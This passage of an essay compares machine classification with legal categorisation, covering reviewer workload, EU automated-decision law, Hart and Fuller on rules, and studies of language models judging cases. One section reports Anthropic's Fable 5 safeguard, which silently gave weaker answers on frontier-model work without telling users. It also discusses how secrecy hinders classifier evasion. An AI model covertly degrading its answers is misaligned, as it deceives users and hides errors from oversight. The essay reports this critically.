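A large chat service has far more flags than Rite Aid's stores did. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million requests a day, the classifier wrongly flagged about 5,000. At five minutes each, reviewing 5,000 flags takes about 417 hours, a day's work for 52 full-time reviewers. Covering weekends as well takes about 73 people, not counting cover for sick leave and holidays.

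The work is also monotonous. Fewer than 2% of the flagged requests in that example were harmful, so a reviewer who reads 96 in an eight-hour shift will find about two. A reviewer who cleared every request without reading it would be right 98% of the time.

Reviewing flagged requests can't reveal what the classifier missed. In the example, it misses five harmful requests among the almost 10 million it lets through. Reviewers reading these at random would have to read about two million to find one, which would take one full-time reviewer roughly 90 years. They have to search where misses are more likely, such as among requests that scored just below the threshold or came from accounts with earlier flags.

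Reading a sample of the flags takes much less time than reading all of them. A random sample of 300 takes 25 hours, about a day's work for three reviewers, and is enough to estimate how often the flags are wrong. But this corrects only the errors in the sample, so other users don't benefit until someone improves the classifier.

Even a person who reviews every case may simply accept the machine's label. From 2014, Polish employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in 100.

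Reviewers may change few labels because the labels are right, so a low rate of changes doesn't prove that they are careless. Cases where the label is known to be wrong provide more useful evidence. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made the software show some wrong scores, and staff were less likely to follow its recommendation in those cases than when the score was right. They had other information about the families, which probably helped them notice the errors.

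People can also err by overruling a correct warning. In Yan's experiment, participants allowed nearly half of the overreach that the AI reviewer had referred to them.

An operator can test its reviewers by adding cases with known answers to their queue. Fifty such cases a day take about four hours to review. If reviewers approve most of the wrong labels in these cases, their approval of other cases is weak evidence that those labels are correct.

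Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, had to decide what counts as human involvement when they classified AI incidents from three public databases. They used four levels:

| Level | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Human support | Acts, with the system as a tool |
| Human in the loop | Approves or carries out each decision before it takes effect |
| Human on the loop | Monitors the system and can intervene |
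| Human out of the loop | Neither reviews the action nor can stop it |

Under the coding rule, a procedure that an organisation applies automatically to every output, such as a threshold or a suspension, has no human in the loop. The person harmed never counts as the human in the loop, so a right to appeal doesn't change the level.

This seems the right way to count. People chose the threshold and may read samples afterwards, but nobody looked at the case before the system acted on it. Otherwise almost every automated system would count as supervised, since someone always designed it. But the levels don't measure how well people review. Rite Aid's system would probably count as having a human in the loop because employees acted on each alert themselves, yet their involvement did little to protect the 11-year-old girl.

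### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Finding false positives through appeals takes less staff time. If 2% of the 5,000 people whose requests are wrongly flagged each day complain, about one reviewer could handle the 100 complaints. But people can complain only about decisions they notice. Rite Aid told its employees not to reveal that it used face recognition, so many customers could not have known why someone was following them.

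Anthropic faced this issue when it launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The system card described a safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models, such as help with training infrastructure or specialised chip design. The biology and cybersecurity classifiers openly sent requests to another model, but under this safeguard Fable 5 would still answer, less effectively. Willison pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* that the original card said the intervention "will not be visible to the user". According to the passage reproduced in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the methods included modifying the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activations.

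Anthropic disclosed that the safeguard existed, but on page 13 of a 319-page document. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* notes that the launch announcement listed the other kinds of safeguard and omitted this one. Even someone who had read page 13 would not have known whether a particular answer was affected.

The company had the safeguard because it thought Fable 5 might speed up other developers who build equally risky systems without comparable protections, though it said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected the safeguard to work against the people most willing to break those terms.

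There is also a good argument for hiding such a safeguard, which is that secrecy makes it harder for people to adapt to the classifier, the problem studied in strategic classification. When people see a block, they know the classifier caught them and can reword the request until the block no longer appears. If the answer merely gets worse, they have to check its quality after every attempt, which is slow and may require expertise they don't have.

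Critics objected to both the restriction and the secrecy. Understanding AI reported that some worried researchers could no longer measure the model's abilities or use it for work in the public interest. AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that a model that silently becomes less intelligent is "categorically misaligned". Fortune reported a more general complaint that a tool should either do what its user asks or make clear that it won't.

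Secrecy also makes each false positive more harmful. A researcher who doesn't know that an answer has been weakened can't discount it, use another tool or report the mistake, and may spend days on a bad design or publish a test result that understates what the model can do. If secrecy makes a false positive ten times as harmful, then by the cost rule the threshold for a rare but serious harm should be about ten times as high, so a hidden safeguard should fire much less readily than a visible one.

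The operator would also learn less about its own errors. Users could not report individual false positives, and a count of fallbacks would not include them, because the original safeguard did not switch models. Anthropic's launch figure of fewer than 5% of sessions covered fallbacks for any reason, so it doesn't show how often this safeguard fired.

Anthropic reversed the decision late on June 10, the day after launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement to WIRED: "We made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic now handles requests that trigger the safeguard as openly as it handles those about biology and cybersecurity. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

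The reversal was right, though the argument for secrecy still has some force because an attacker now gets a clear signal. But the notice reveals only that the safeguard fired, and perhaps the category, not which part of the request triggered it or how close the request was to the threshold. Honest users need to know that the answer came from a weaker model and where to object, and Anthropic can tell them this without explaining how to avoid the classifier.

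### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right applies whatever the operator's own policy.

The article has three exceptions: when the decision is necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, and when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

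A chatbot's refusal to answer one question will rarely be significant enough for Article 22, but suspending an account that someone needs for work might be. Wrongly treating an adult as a minor, as OpenAI's age prediction can do, is a harder case and probably depends on what the person loses.

Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a company can't avoid Article 22 by adding a person who simply approves every result. The oversight must be meaningful, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

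The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and supplied this score to banks. A woman whose loan application had failed wanted to know more about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision.

The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. According to the national court, a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. If only the bank's final step counted, neither company could have been made to explain the score to the applicant, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA would not have been responsible for the decision.

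This matters when one company supplies the classifier and another acts on its labels. The supplier can't rely on the customer's freedom to ignore a label if the customer almost never ignores one. Evidence of how often people depart from the label, such as the Polish figure, may therefore help determine who is legally responsible, as well as how good the review is.

In February 2025, the court ruled on how much an operator has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had judged her not creditworthy enough. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

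The court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form she can understand. A complex formula isn't enough, but it may be sufficient to show how far the result would have changed with different personal data, for example that an applicant with one fewer unpaid bill would have passed. If the agency claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

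Such an explanation is narrower than the reasons a court gives for a judgment, but it can help someone find a mistake. A person who learns that an unpaid bill caused the refusal can prove that she paid it. To give the explanation, the operator needs a record of the data and classifier version used in the decision. The more complex the classifier, the harder it is to give an explanation that is both simple and true.

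The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output and stop it. If a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This rule would probably cover a system like Rite Aid's if it were used in the EU.

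The duty was to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27 postponed it, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It now applies from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. The GDPR's rules apply in the meantime.

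The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Companies seldom volunteer such information. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the involved companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and found that the companies had reported only 33 of the incidents in those filings. The filings are meant for investors, so many incidents would not obviously belong in them. But the researchers also give examples of companies that did correct their systems, and attribute these corrections to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. Cruise, for example, recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles after the San Francisco crash.

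## How law puts cases into categories

Courts also have to put facts into categories before they can act on them. A judge who rules that a delivery driver is an employee rather than a contractor has usually also settled whether the driver gets holiday pay. Legal categorisation means deciding that certain facts fall under a legal concept, which brings the consequences the law attaches to that concept.

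### Vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the Oxford legal philosopher Hart (1958) imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart called the clear cases the core of the word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. People could not communicate in general words unless they agreed on some clear cases, but nature and human invention keep producing things that resemble those cases in some ways and not in others.

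Logic can't settle the doubtful cases. A rule against vehicles excludes roller skates if they are vehicles, but the dispute is about whether they are. Facts don't come already classified, so Hart concluded that whoever classifies them "must make a decision which is not dictated to him". That decision can still be better or worse, depending on what the law ought to achieve.

Hart was answering the American legal realists, who stressed how much freedom judges have. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Hart thought many of them had generalised from difficult appeals and underestimated how often a rule applies without dispute.

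In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart borrowed the term "open texture" from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Lawyers often use it for any kind of vagueness, but Schauer points out that Waismann meant something more specific. A rule that drivers must switch on their lights after dark is vague about dusk, as its drafters can foresee. Open texture is the possibility that even a precise word becomes doubtful when something unforeseen happens. The philosopher J. L. Austin imagined a bird that meets every known test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. Careful drafting can reduce vagueness, but it cannot rule out unforeseen cases like this.

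### The truck on a pedestal

In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, a reply to Hart, Fuller (1958) denied that words alone decide how a rule applies, even in clear cases. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park, and others who think it would be an eyesore invoke the rule against vehicles. The truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car is, yet it is far from clear that the rule should exclude it. Fuller argued that an ordinary car seems an easy case only because it would be both noisy and dangerous, so the rule would cover it whether its purpose was quiet or safety.

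Fuller's second example is a law that punishes sleeping in a railway station with a five-dollar fine. Police arrest a passenger who had nodded off sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the second man and freed the first would be unfaithful to the law.

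Schauer prefers the railway example, because someone could argue that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, whereas the passenger was certainly asleep. He also thinks Fuller's examples undercut part of Fuller's own theory. If the patriots had wanted a bed of poppies as their memorial, nobody would have thought of the rule against vehicles. The truck is a puzzle only because "vehicle" has a meaning that people understand before they ask about the rule's purpose.

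Fuller showed that applying a rule's clear wording can give a bad result, and that a judge then has to choose between the wording and the purpose, though wording may still settle other cases. Hart accepted in 1983 that a legal system could use purpose or intention to separate clear cases from doubtful ones. The remaining dispute was whether a legal system must do so, as Fuller believed, or merely may.

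The difference between the two men in the station also matters for criminal law, because freeing the passenger only makes an exception to the rule, while fining the man with the blanket punishes him for sleeping when he had not slept. A person who reads a law to find out what it forbids should be able to rely on its words.

### When a rule doesn't fit its purpose

Schauer developed a general account of this problem in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). One of its examples is a restaurant that bans dogs to keep them from bothering the customers. The rule is over-inclusive because it bans quiet dogs that would bother nobody, and under-inclusive because it allows shouting children. Almost any rule will have both faults, because a category that is easy to recognise rarely matches the rule's purpose exactly.

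The owner could tell the waiters to admit any dog that seems harmless. But then the waiters would be applying the rule's purpose, and the rule would be only a rough guide to it. In Schauer's account, people follow a rule only if they treat its category as a reason to act even when doing so doesn't serve the rule's purpose.

Following a rule even when it seems wrong can reduce the number of errors, though it sounds irrational. Suppose a rule gives the wrong result in 50 of every 1,000 cases. Officials who may depart from it whenever they think it is wrong might correct 40 of those errors but wrongly depart from it in 60 other cases, leaving 70 errors. With better officials, allowing departures could easily reduce errors instead. Schauer says we must accept some bad results if we are not to give judges, bureaucrats and police officers the power to change a rule in favour of what they think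 best, since they may be mistaken.

Courts sometimes refuse to follow a statute's literal wording when the result would be unjust. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a New York case, Elmer Palmer had killed his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the will. The majority and the dissenting judge agreed that the statute on wills, read literally, gave him the property, but the majority refused to let him have it. Few people would want the opposite result, but the case also shows how much a court can do once it puts purpose or justice above wording.

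### Deciding before or after people act

A legislature can also leave a category open on purpose. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, for example by setting a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court decides afterwards what the law required.

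Rules generally cost more to create, because lawmakers have to work out the details in advance. Standards cost more to use, because people have to guess what a court will decide and the court then has to decide it. Suppose a rule costs $100,000 to write and $10 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs $10,000 to write and $100 to apply. The rule is cheaper overall only if there are more than 1,000 cases, so a rule for a rare situation may never be worth writing.

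People are also more likely to comply with a rule if they can easily find out what it requires. Montana once relied on a law that only required people to drive in a "reasonable and prudent" way. The state's highest court struck it down in 1998 because it gave drivers too little idea of what speed was legal.

Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as a separate question from its timing, a distinction he repeats in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), so a rule isn't necessarily cruder than a standard. A speed limit could vary with the weather, traffic and vehicle type, and a court applying a standard could ignore all of these. If lawmakers can foresee the relevant differences between cases, they can write a detailed rule that fits as well as a standard would. A standard has a clear advantage in fit when they can't foresee them, as with Waismann's open texture.

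### How a court reaches a category

Schauer thinks Hart almost certainly took his park example from *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). William McBoyle had arranged for a stolen aeroplane to be flown from Illinois to Oklahoma. A federal law of 1919 made it a crime to take a stolen motor vehicle across state lines, and defined a motor vehicle as a car, truck, wagon, motorcycle or "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails".

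The definition gave the prosecution a good argument, since an aeroplane propels itself, carries people and doesn't run on rails. In McBoyle's favour, everything the list named travels on land, and "vehicle" usually brings to mind something that does. Congress also knew about aeroplanes in 1919 and did not mention them.

The trial court convicted McBoyle and an appeals court upheld the conviction, but the Supreme Court reversed it. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted that "vehicle" can sometimes include an aircraft. He read it more narrowly here because he thought a criminal law should give people fair warning in language they commonly understand. The decision meant that an aeroplane was not a vehicle under that law, though other laws could still classify it as one.

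Both sides can also argue about earlier decisions. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* describes the traditional view, in which a lawyer finds a similarity between an earlier case and the present one and argues that the court should decide the present one the same way. The opposing lawyer tries to distinguish the earlier case by finding a difference that matters. In common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, a judge generally must follow a relevant decision of a higher court unless she can distinguish it.

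The judge also has to give reasons. Bench-Capon observes in *The Need for Good Old Fashioned AI and Law* that a judge who makes a new rule has the power to settle the case in front of her, so the rule can't be wrong about that case. But the rule succeeds only if it survives any appeal and other lawyers come to accept it, so her justification has to persuade them. The losing side can also use the written reasons to show a higher court where the judge went wrong.

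### Categories that change with each case

Levi (1949), in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning*, called law a "moving classification system". Judges classify a new case under existing categories, but doing so may change what those categories mean. Levi thought this happens with statutes too, as successive court opinions add meaning to their words.

His main example is the liability of people who make or sell dangerous goods. In the nineteenth century, a careless seller generally owed compensation only to the person who had bought the product from him. In 1852, a New York court made an exception for a woman who had swallowed belladonna, a poison, from a jar labelled extract of dandelion. Her husband had bought the jar through intermediaries, but the court reasoned that mislabelled poison was an especially dangerous kind of product.

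Later courts had to decide what else was dangerous enough. They allowed claims over a painters' scaffold, a bottle of aerated water and a large coffee urn, none of which is dangerous in the way that poison is. By 1916, when New York's highest court decided Donald MacPherson's claim against Buick over a car with a defective wheel, it was hard to tell the exception from the rule. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, accepted the outcomes of the earlier successful claims but replaced the category that had justified them with a broader one. A manufacturer was now responsible if a product was likely to endanger people when carelessly made and the manufacturer knew that people other than the buyer would use it.

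Henderson and Bench-Capon (2019), in *Describing the Development of Case Law*, divide this process into three stages. Courts first refine a rule until it has a fairly sharp boundary. They then add exceptions and separate rules for cases that don't fit. When there are too many of these, a court combines them into a new rule and the process starts again. The paper illustrates the stages with an invented welfare benefit for people whom nobody expects to work:

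| Claimant | Decision | Rule after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 4 | Pay | Pay children |
| Aged 40 | Refuse | Pay only children |
| Aged 17 | Pay | Pay only minors |
| Aged 90 | Pay | Pay minors, and elderly people under a separate rule |
| Aged 20, in full-time education | Pay | As before, with an exception for full-time students |
| Aged 35, back in full-time education | Refuse | The exception covers only people who never left education |
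| Aged 70, in prison | Refuse | Pay people outside working age or still in education, except prisoners |

Before the last case, the court merges the separate rules into a single rule about working age. The merged rule would not change the result for any earlier claimant, although nobody had mentioned working age when the four-year-old applied.

Each decision could have gone the other way. In the 17-year-old's case, the losing side argued that payments should stop at the school-leaving age, then 16. The court's choice of word also affects future cases. If Parliament lowered the age of majority to 16, a rule about minors would exclude 17-year-olds even if no court had reconsidered the rule. Henderson and Bench-Capon suggest that when two rules fit past decisions equally well, a judge may prefer the existing one, or change it to reflect a shift in society.

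### Tort or contract after a car accident

Sometimes a category determines which place's law applies. In *Levy v. Daniels' U-Drive Auto Renting Co.* (1928), a man rented a car in Connecticut and drove it to Massachusetts, where his careless driving injured a passenger. The passenger sued the rental company. A Connecticut statute made a company that rented out a car liable for damage the renter caused with it, but Massachusetts law did not.

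For a tort, meaning a wrongful injury outside any agreement, courts at the time applied the law of the place where the injury happened. For a contract, they generally applied the law of the place where the parties had made it.

| Label | Place that counts | Law that applies | Can the company be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tort | Where the injury happened | Massachusetts | No |
| Contract | Where the parties made the agreement | Connecticut | Yes |

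The company argued that the claim was about careless driving and therefore a tort. The passenger argued that the company's duty came from the rental agreement, because the statute added that duty to every such agreement made in Connecticut. Connecticut's highest court agreed with the passenger, even though he had not signed the agreement. It reasoned that the statute was meant to make companies rent to careful drivers, and that this purpose applied to a car rented in Connecticut wherever the accident happened.

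Both labels fit the facts, since there was a contract and a careless injury. The court chose between them partly by looking at the statute's purpose, much as Fuller recommended. A critic could say the court started from the law it wanted to apply and worked back to the label.

Many American courts later stopped deciding such cases by label and place alone. In *Babcock v. Jackson* (1963), a driver from New York injured his passenger, also from New York, on a weekend trip to Ontario. Ontario law barred passengers from suing their drivers. The claim was undisputedly a tort, but New York's highest court applied New York law because the people, the car and its insurance all came from there. In Kaplow's terms, this approach replaces a rule with something closer to a standard. The result no longer depends solely on where the car crashed, but drivers and insurers have more difficulty knowing in advance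 which law will apply.

### How courts deal with doubt

A court usually can't abstain. If the evidence leaves a judge undecided about who caused a crash, she still has to rule for one side. The burden of proof determines which side loses if she is undecided, and the standard of proof determines how strong that side's evidence has to be to win. In most civil cases, the claimant has to show that their version of the facts is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

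These standards apply to doubt about facts, not to doubt about meaning, such as whether the word "vehicle" covers roller skates. Judges have separate principles for doubt about meaning. One is to read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused.

A standard of proof resembles a classifier's threshold. If wrongly ruling for the claimant is as bad as wrongly ruling for the defendant, the threshold that minimizes expected harm is 50%, which matches the civil standard. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

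The harm that wrong verdicts do is a good explanation for why criminal courts demand more evidence than civil ones. It is a weaker explanation for why criminal courts apply the same standard to shoplifting and murder, since wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals both do far more harm in murder cases. Courts also generally refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt. Even if they did, it would be hard to check whether jurors' estimates were calibrated, because there is often no independent way to find out who was guilty.

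The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised a deeper objection in 1977. Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 paid, and the organiser has no record of who paid. The probability that any one spectator got in without paying is 50.1%. If that met the civil standard, the organiser could sue all 1,000 and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid.

Ruling against every spectator produces 499 mistakes and ruling for every spectator produces 501, so a simple count of errors favours the organiser. Yet most people think he should lose, because he has no evidence about what any particular spectator did. A spectator who paid could have done nothing to avoid losing. One reply is that courts should reject such claims so that organisers issue tickets and keep records. That seems sensible, but it means that a probability above 50% is not always enough to win a case.

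Claims with several parts also pose a problem. Suppose a claimant has to prove that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury, and each is 60% likely, independently of the other. Each part meets the standard, but the chance that both are true is only 36%. A court could apply the threshold to the whole claim, though judges often tell juries to consider each part separately. Some scholars of evidence, including Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, argue that juries instead compare the two sides' explanations and choose the more plausible one. This theory fits the rodeo case better, since the organiser has no explanation of how any particular spectator got in.

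Courts and lawmakers also use presumptions, which are assumptions that hold until there is enough evidence against them. Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on armed conflict, requires armed forces to consider a person a civilian when in doubt. The category matters because armed forces may not deliberately attack civilians except while those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting.

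The article does not specify how much doubt is needed for the presumption of civilian status to apply. A soldier who is 99% sure that someone is a fighter still has some doubt, so on a strict reading he could hardly ever attack anyone out of uniform. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that it understood the presumption to apply only if substantial doubt remained after an assessment of the available information. It added that the presumption did not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. This version is easier for commanders to follow, but it gives less protection to a civilian whom they have confidently mistaken for a fighter.

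## Where machine and legal categorisation differ

People who compare classifiers with courts usually point to five differences. A classifier predicts a label, while a court's ruling settles the matter. A court can reshape a category to deal with a new case. It must give reasons that bind later cases, it hears the person affected before it decides, and its errors can be corrected through an established procedure.

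Each of these differences could come from the technology or from the institution around it. One way to tell is to imagine that a country appoints a language model as a judge and keeps the court's procedures and appeals, while an AI company hires a retired judge to decide which requests to block. A difference comes from the technology if it moves with the model, and from the institution if it stays with the court.

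### Predicting an answer and settling it

If a car's software labels a pedestrian as a plastic bag, the label is wrong whatever anyone decides afterwards. A final ruling on what a statute means can't be wrong in quite that way. Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the US Supreme Court in 1953 that "we are infallible only because we are final". For example, once the court had ruled in McBoyle v. United States that the law on stolen vehicles did not cover aeroplanes, that was what the law meant.

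Judge Kevin Newsom, who sits on a US federal appeals court, has used a language model's predictions without treating them as rulings. One of his cases concerned whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Dictionaries didn't help enough, so he asked ChatGPT how people ordinarily use the word. He treated the answer as evidence of usage, and Harvard Law School reports that he does not think judges should ask a model to decide the question in a case. *Against AI Jurisprudence*, by Pruss and Allen, rejects even the more modest claim that models can supply objective evidence of what a legal text means.

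A company's decision, like a court's, can settle what belongs in a category, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. For example, only Anthropic had the authority to decide whether its policy allowed the requests behind the 11 possible breaks that testers reported in Fable 5.1. Courts also decide questions of fact, and can get them wrong. A court can convict a man of a robbery he didn't commit, and he is then guilty in law until a court overturns the verdict.

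Companies and courts both predict when they decide what happened and settle a question when they decide what a term covers. The remaining difference is how far their decisions reach. A company can decide what its service will answer, while a court can order that someone's house be taken, and officials will enforce the order.

A court has the power to settle a dispute, and language models may acquire some of that power by contract. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform for resolving disputes. If two companies agreed to be bound by a model's award, the award would settle their dispute even if the model had learned only to predict what human arbitrators would decide.

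### Can a model see past the wording?

To reshape a category sensibly, a decision-maker has to notice when a rule's wording and its purpose conflict. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested this in five experiments with 13 models. One of their rules was a restaurant's ban on dogs, much like Schauer's, meant to stop pets from disturbing customers:

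| Who enters | Breaks the wording? | Defeats the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| A man with an unruly dog | Yes | Yes |
| A blind man with a well-trained guide dog | Yes | No |
| A man with a naughty monkey | No | Yes |
| Colleagues meeting over dinner | No | No |

In the first experiment, 115 people and four models read such stories about four rules and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the person had broken the rule. Some read stories that were already on the internet, and others read new versions written so that they could not have been in the models' training data.

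Both a rule's wording and its purpose affected the ratings given by people and by every model. Breaking the wording raised people's ratings by 3.08 points in the old stories and 2.78 points in the new ones. Nobody had predicted this difference, but all four models also gave the wording less weight in the new stories, which would be hard to explain if they had only memorised published answers.

A later experiment used four newer, mostly smaller models, with varied instructions and a reversed rating scale. The correlation between their average ratings and people's was typically about 0.91 and never below 0.775.

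These correlations sound more impressive than they are, since wording and purpose agree in half of the stories. Suppose that breaking the wording raises people's ratings by t points and defeating the purpose raises them by p, with no other influences. Someone who looked only at the wording would then have a correlation with people of

t / √(t² + p²).

With t = 3 and p = 2, the result is 0.83, although this person would be wrong about the guide dog and the monkey. The better evidence is that purpose had a separate effect in every model, regardless of the instructions or scale used.

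So the models do more than match words, at least for simple rules. But someone who can see that the guide dog is harmless may still be unwilling, or not allowed, to let it in.

### The war crimes appeal and the car accident

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, which varied in whether the defendant was presented as sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

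GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, while the opposite was true of the judges' decisions. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved like GPT-4o.

To get the model to behave more like the judges, Posner and Saran then asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. The model's response acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. This account comes from *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that an AI model drafted and Posner and Saran edited.

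Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a car accident case that Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had given to 61 federal judges. The judges had 50 minutes and realistic materials to decide which state's law applied, as the courts did in *Levy* and *Babcock*. Klerman and Spamann varied the law, whether it took the form of a rule or a standard, and which party was more sympathetic. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did.

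Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome in 100% of its runs, significantly more often than the judges. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. These results cover one narrow question for which the researchers could identify the correct answer. They are little evidence of how the models would perform in cases where lawyers disagree about what the law is.

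The two experiments also gave different results for human judges. Sympathy influenced them in the war crimes case but not in the car accident case. Perhaps a war criminal's character matters more to judges than a driver's, or perhaps the samples were too small. One experiment split 31 judges across four versions and the other split 61 across eight, so each version had only about eight judges. It is therefore too simple to say that judges follow sympathy and models follow the law.

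### Is departing from the rule an error?

*Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error but acknowledges that a judge who departs from a surface reading of a standard may be using the discretion it gives her. Posner and Saran defended such departures in their first paper. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, quotes their argument that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad outcome.

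They also argue that GPT-4o probably did worse than the judges because it decided like a student. This argument holds only if experienced judges decide such cases better than students, which the experiment didn't test. The students might have followed precedent more closely because they had recently learned it, or because they wanted to show the researchers that they knew it.

The direction of the departures is more informative, because random mistakes should fall on both sides about equally. In an earlier summary of the car accident experiment, Klerman and Spamann (2021) reported that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap on damages. In a later summary, published by Lutzi (2023), they described some bias in favour of the injured claimant under both the rule and the standard.

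This pattern suggests that at least some judges thought an injured person should get full compensation, but it doesn't show that they were right to award it. A legislature that caps damages has usually considered the argument for full compensation and rejected it, and the defendant is entitled to rely on the cap. Some departures were also mistakes. Posner said in a lecture on the experiments that the judges occasionally got the facts or the law wrong.

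A judge who departs from a rule for good reason should be able to say so, as the majority did in Elmer Palmer's inheritance case. Other judges can then decide whether the exception was justified. If the judge doesn't mention the departure, nobody can tell whether it was a considered judgement or a mistake, so it deserves less trust even if the result seems fair.

### Law or justice, but not both

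Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, provide the most direct evidence on how models handle this conflict. In six experiments totalling about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges.

People balanced the legal rule against what seemed just in the particular case. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and those told to decide by justice disregarded the law. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

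This need not contradict Nunes and colleagues, whose models did weigh purpose, because purpose is different from justice and sympathy. The purpose of a ban on dogs helps explain what the ban means, so even a strict reader may consult it. Justice can be a reason to set the rule aside even when its meaning is clear, and sympathy may have nothing to do with the rule. A model could be good at finding a rule's purpose and still make no exception for a likeable defendant.

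*JusticeAxis* is a newer and broader test. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, collected 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's actual judgment, one that applied the statute regardless of circumstances, and one that relied on grounds without legal support. The researchers then recorded which of the three each model's decision came closest to. The results for 128 cases include:

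| Model | Closest to the court | Too rigid | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |

The four commercial models came closest to the court's own judgment in 84% to 94% of cases, though some of the outcomes may have been in their training data, because the cases were over and their recordings public. When these models missed, they tended to be too rigid, which fits the other experiments. Qwen, a smaller model that anyone can download, more often erred in the other direction, so rigidity is evidently not a fixed property of language models.

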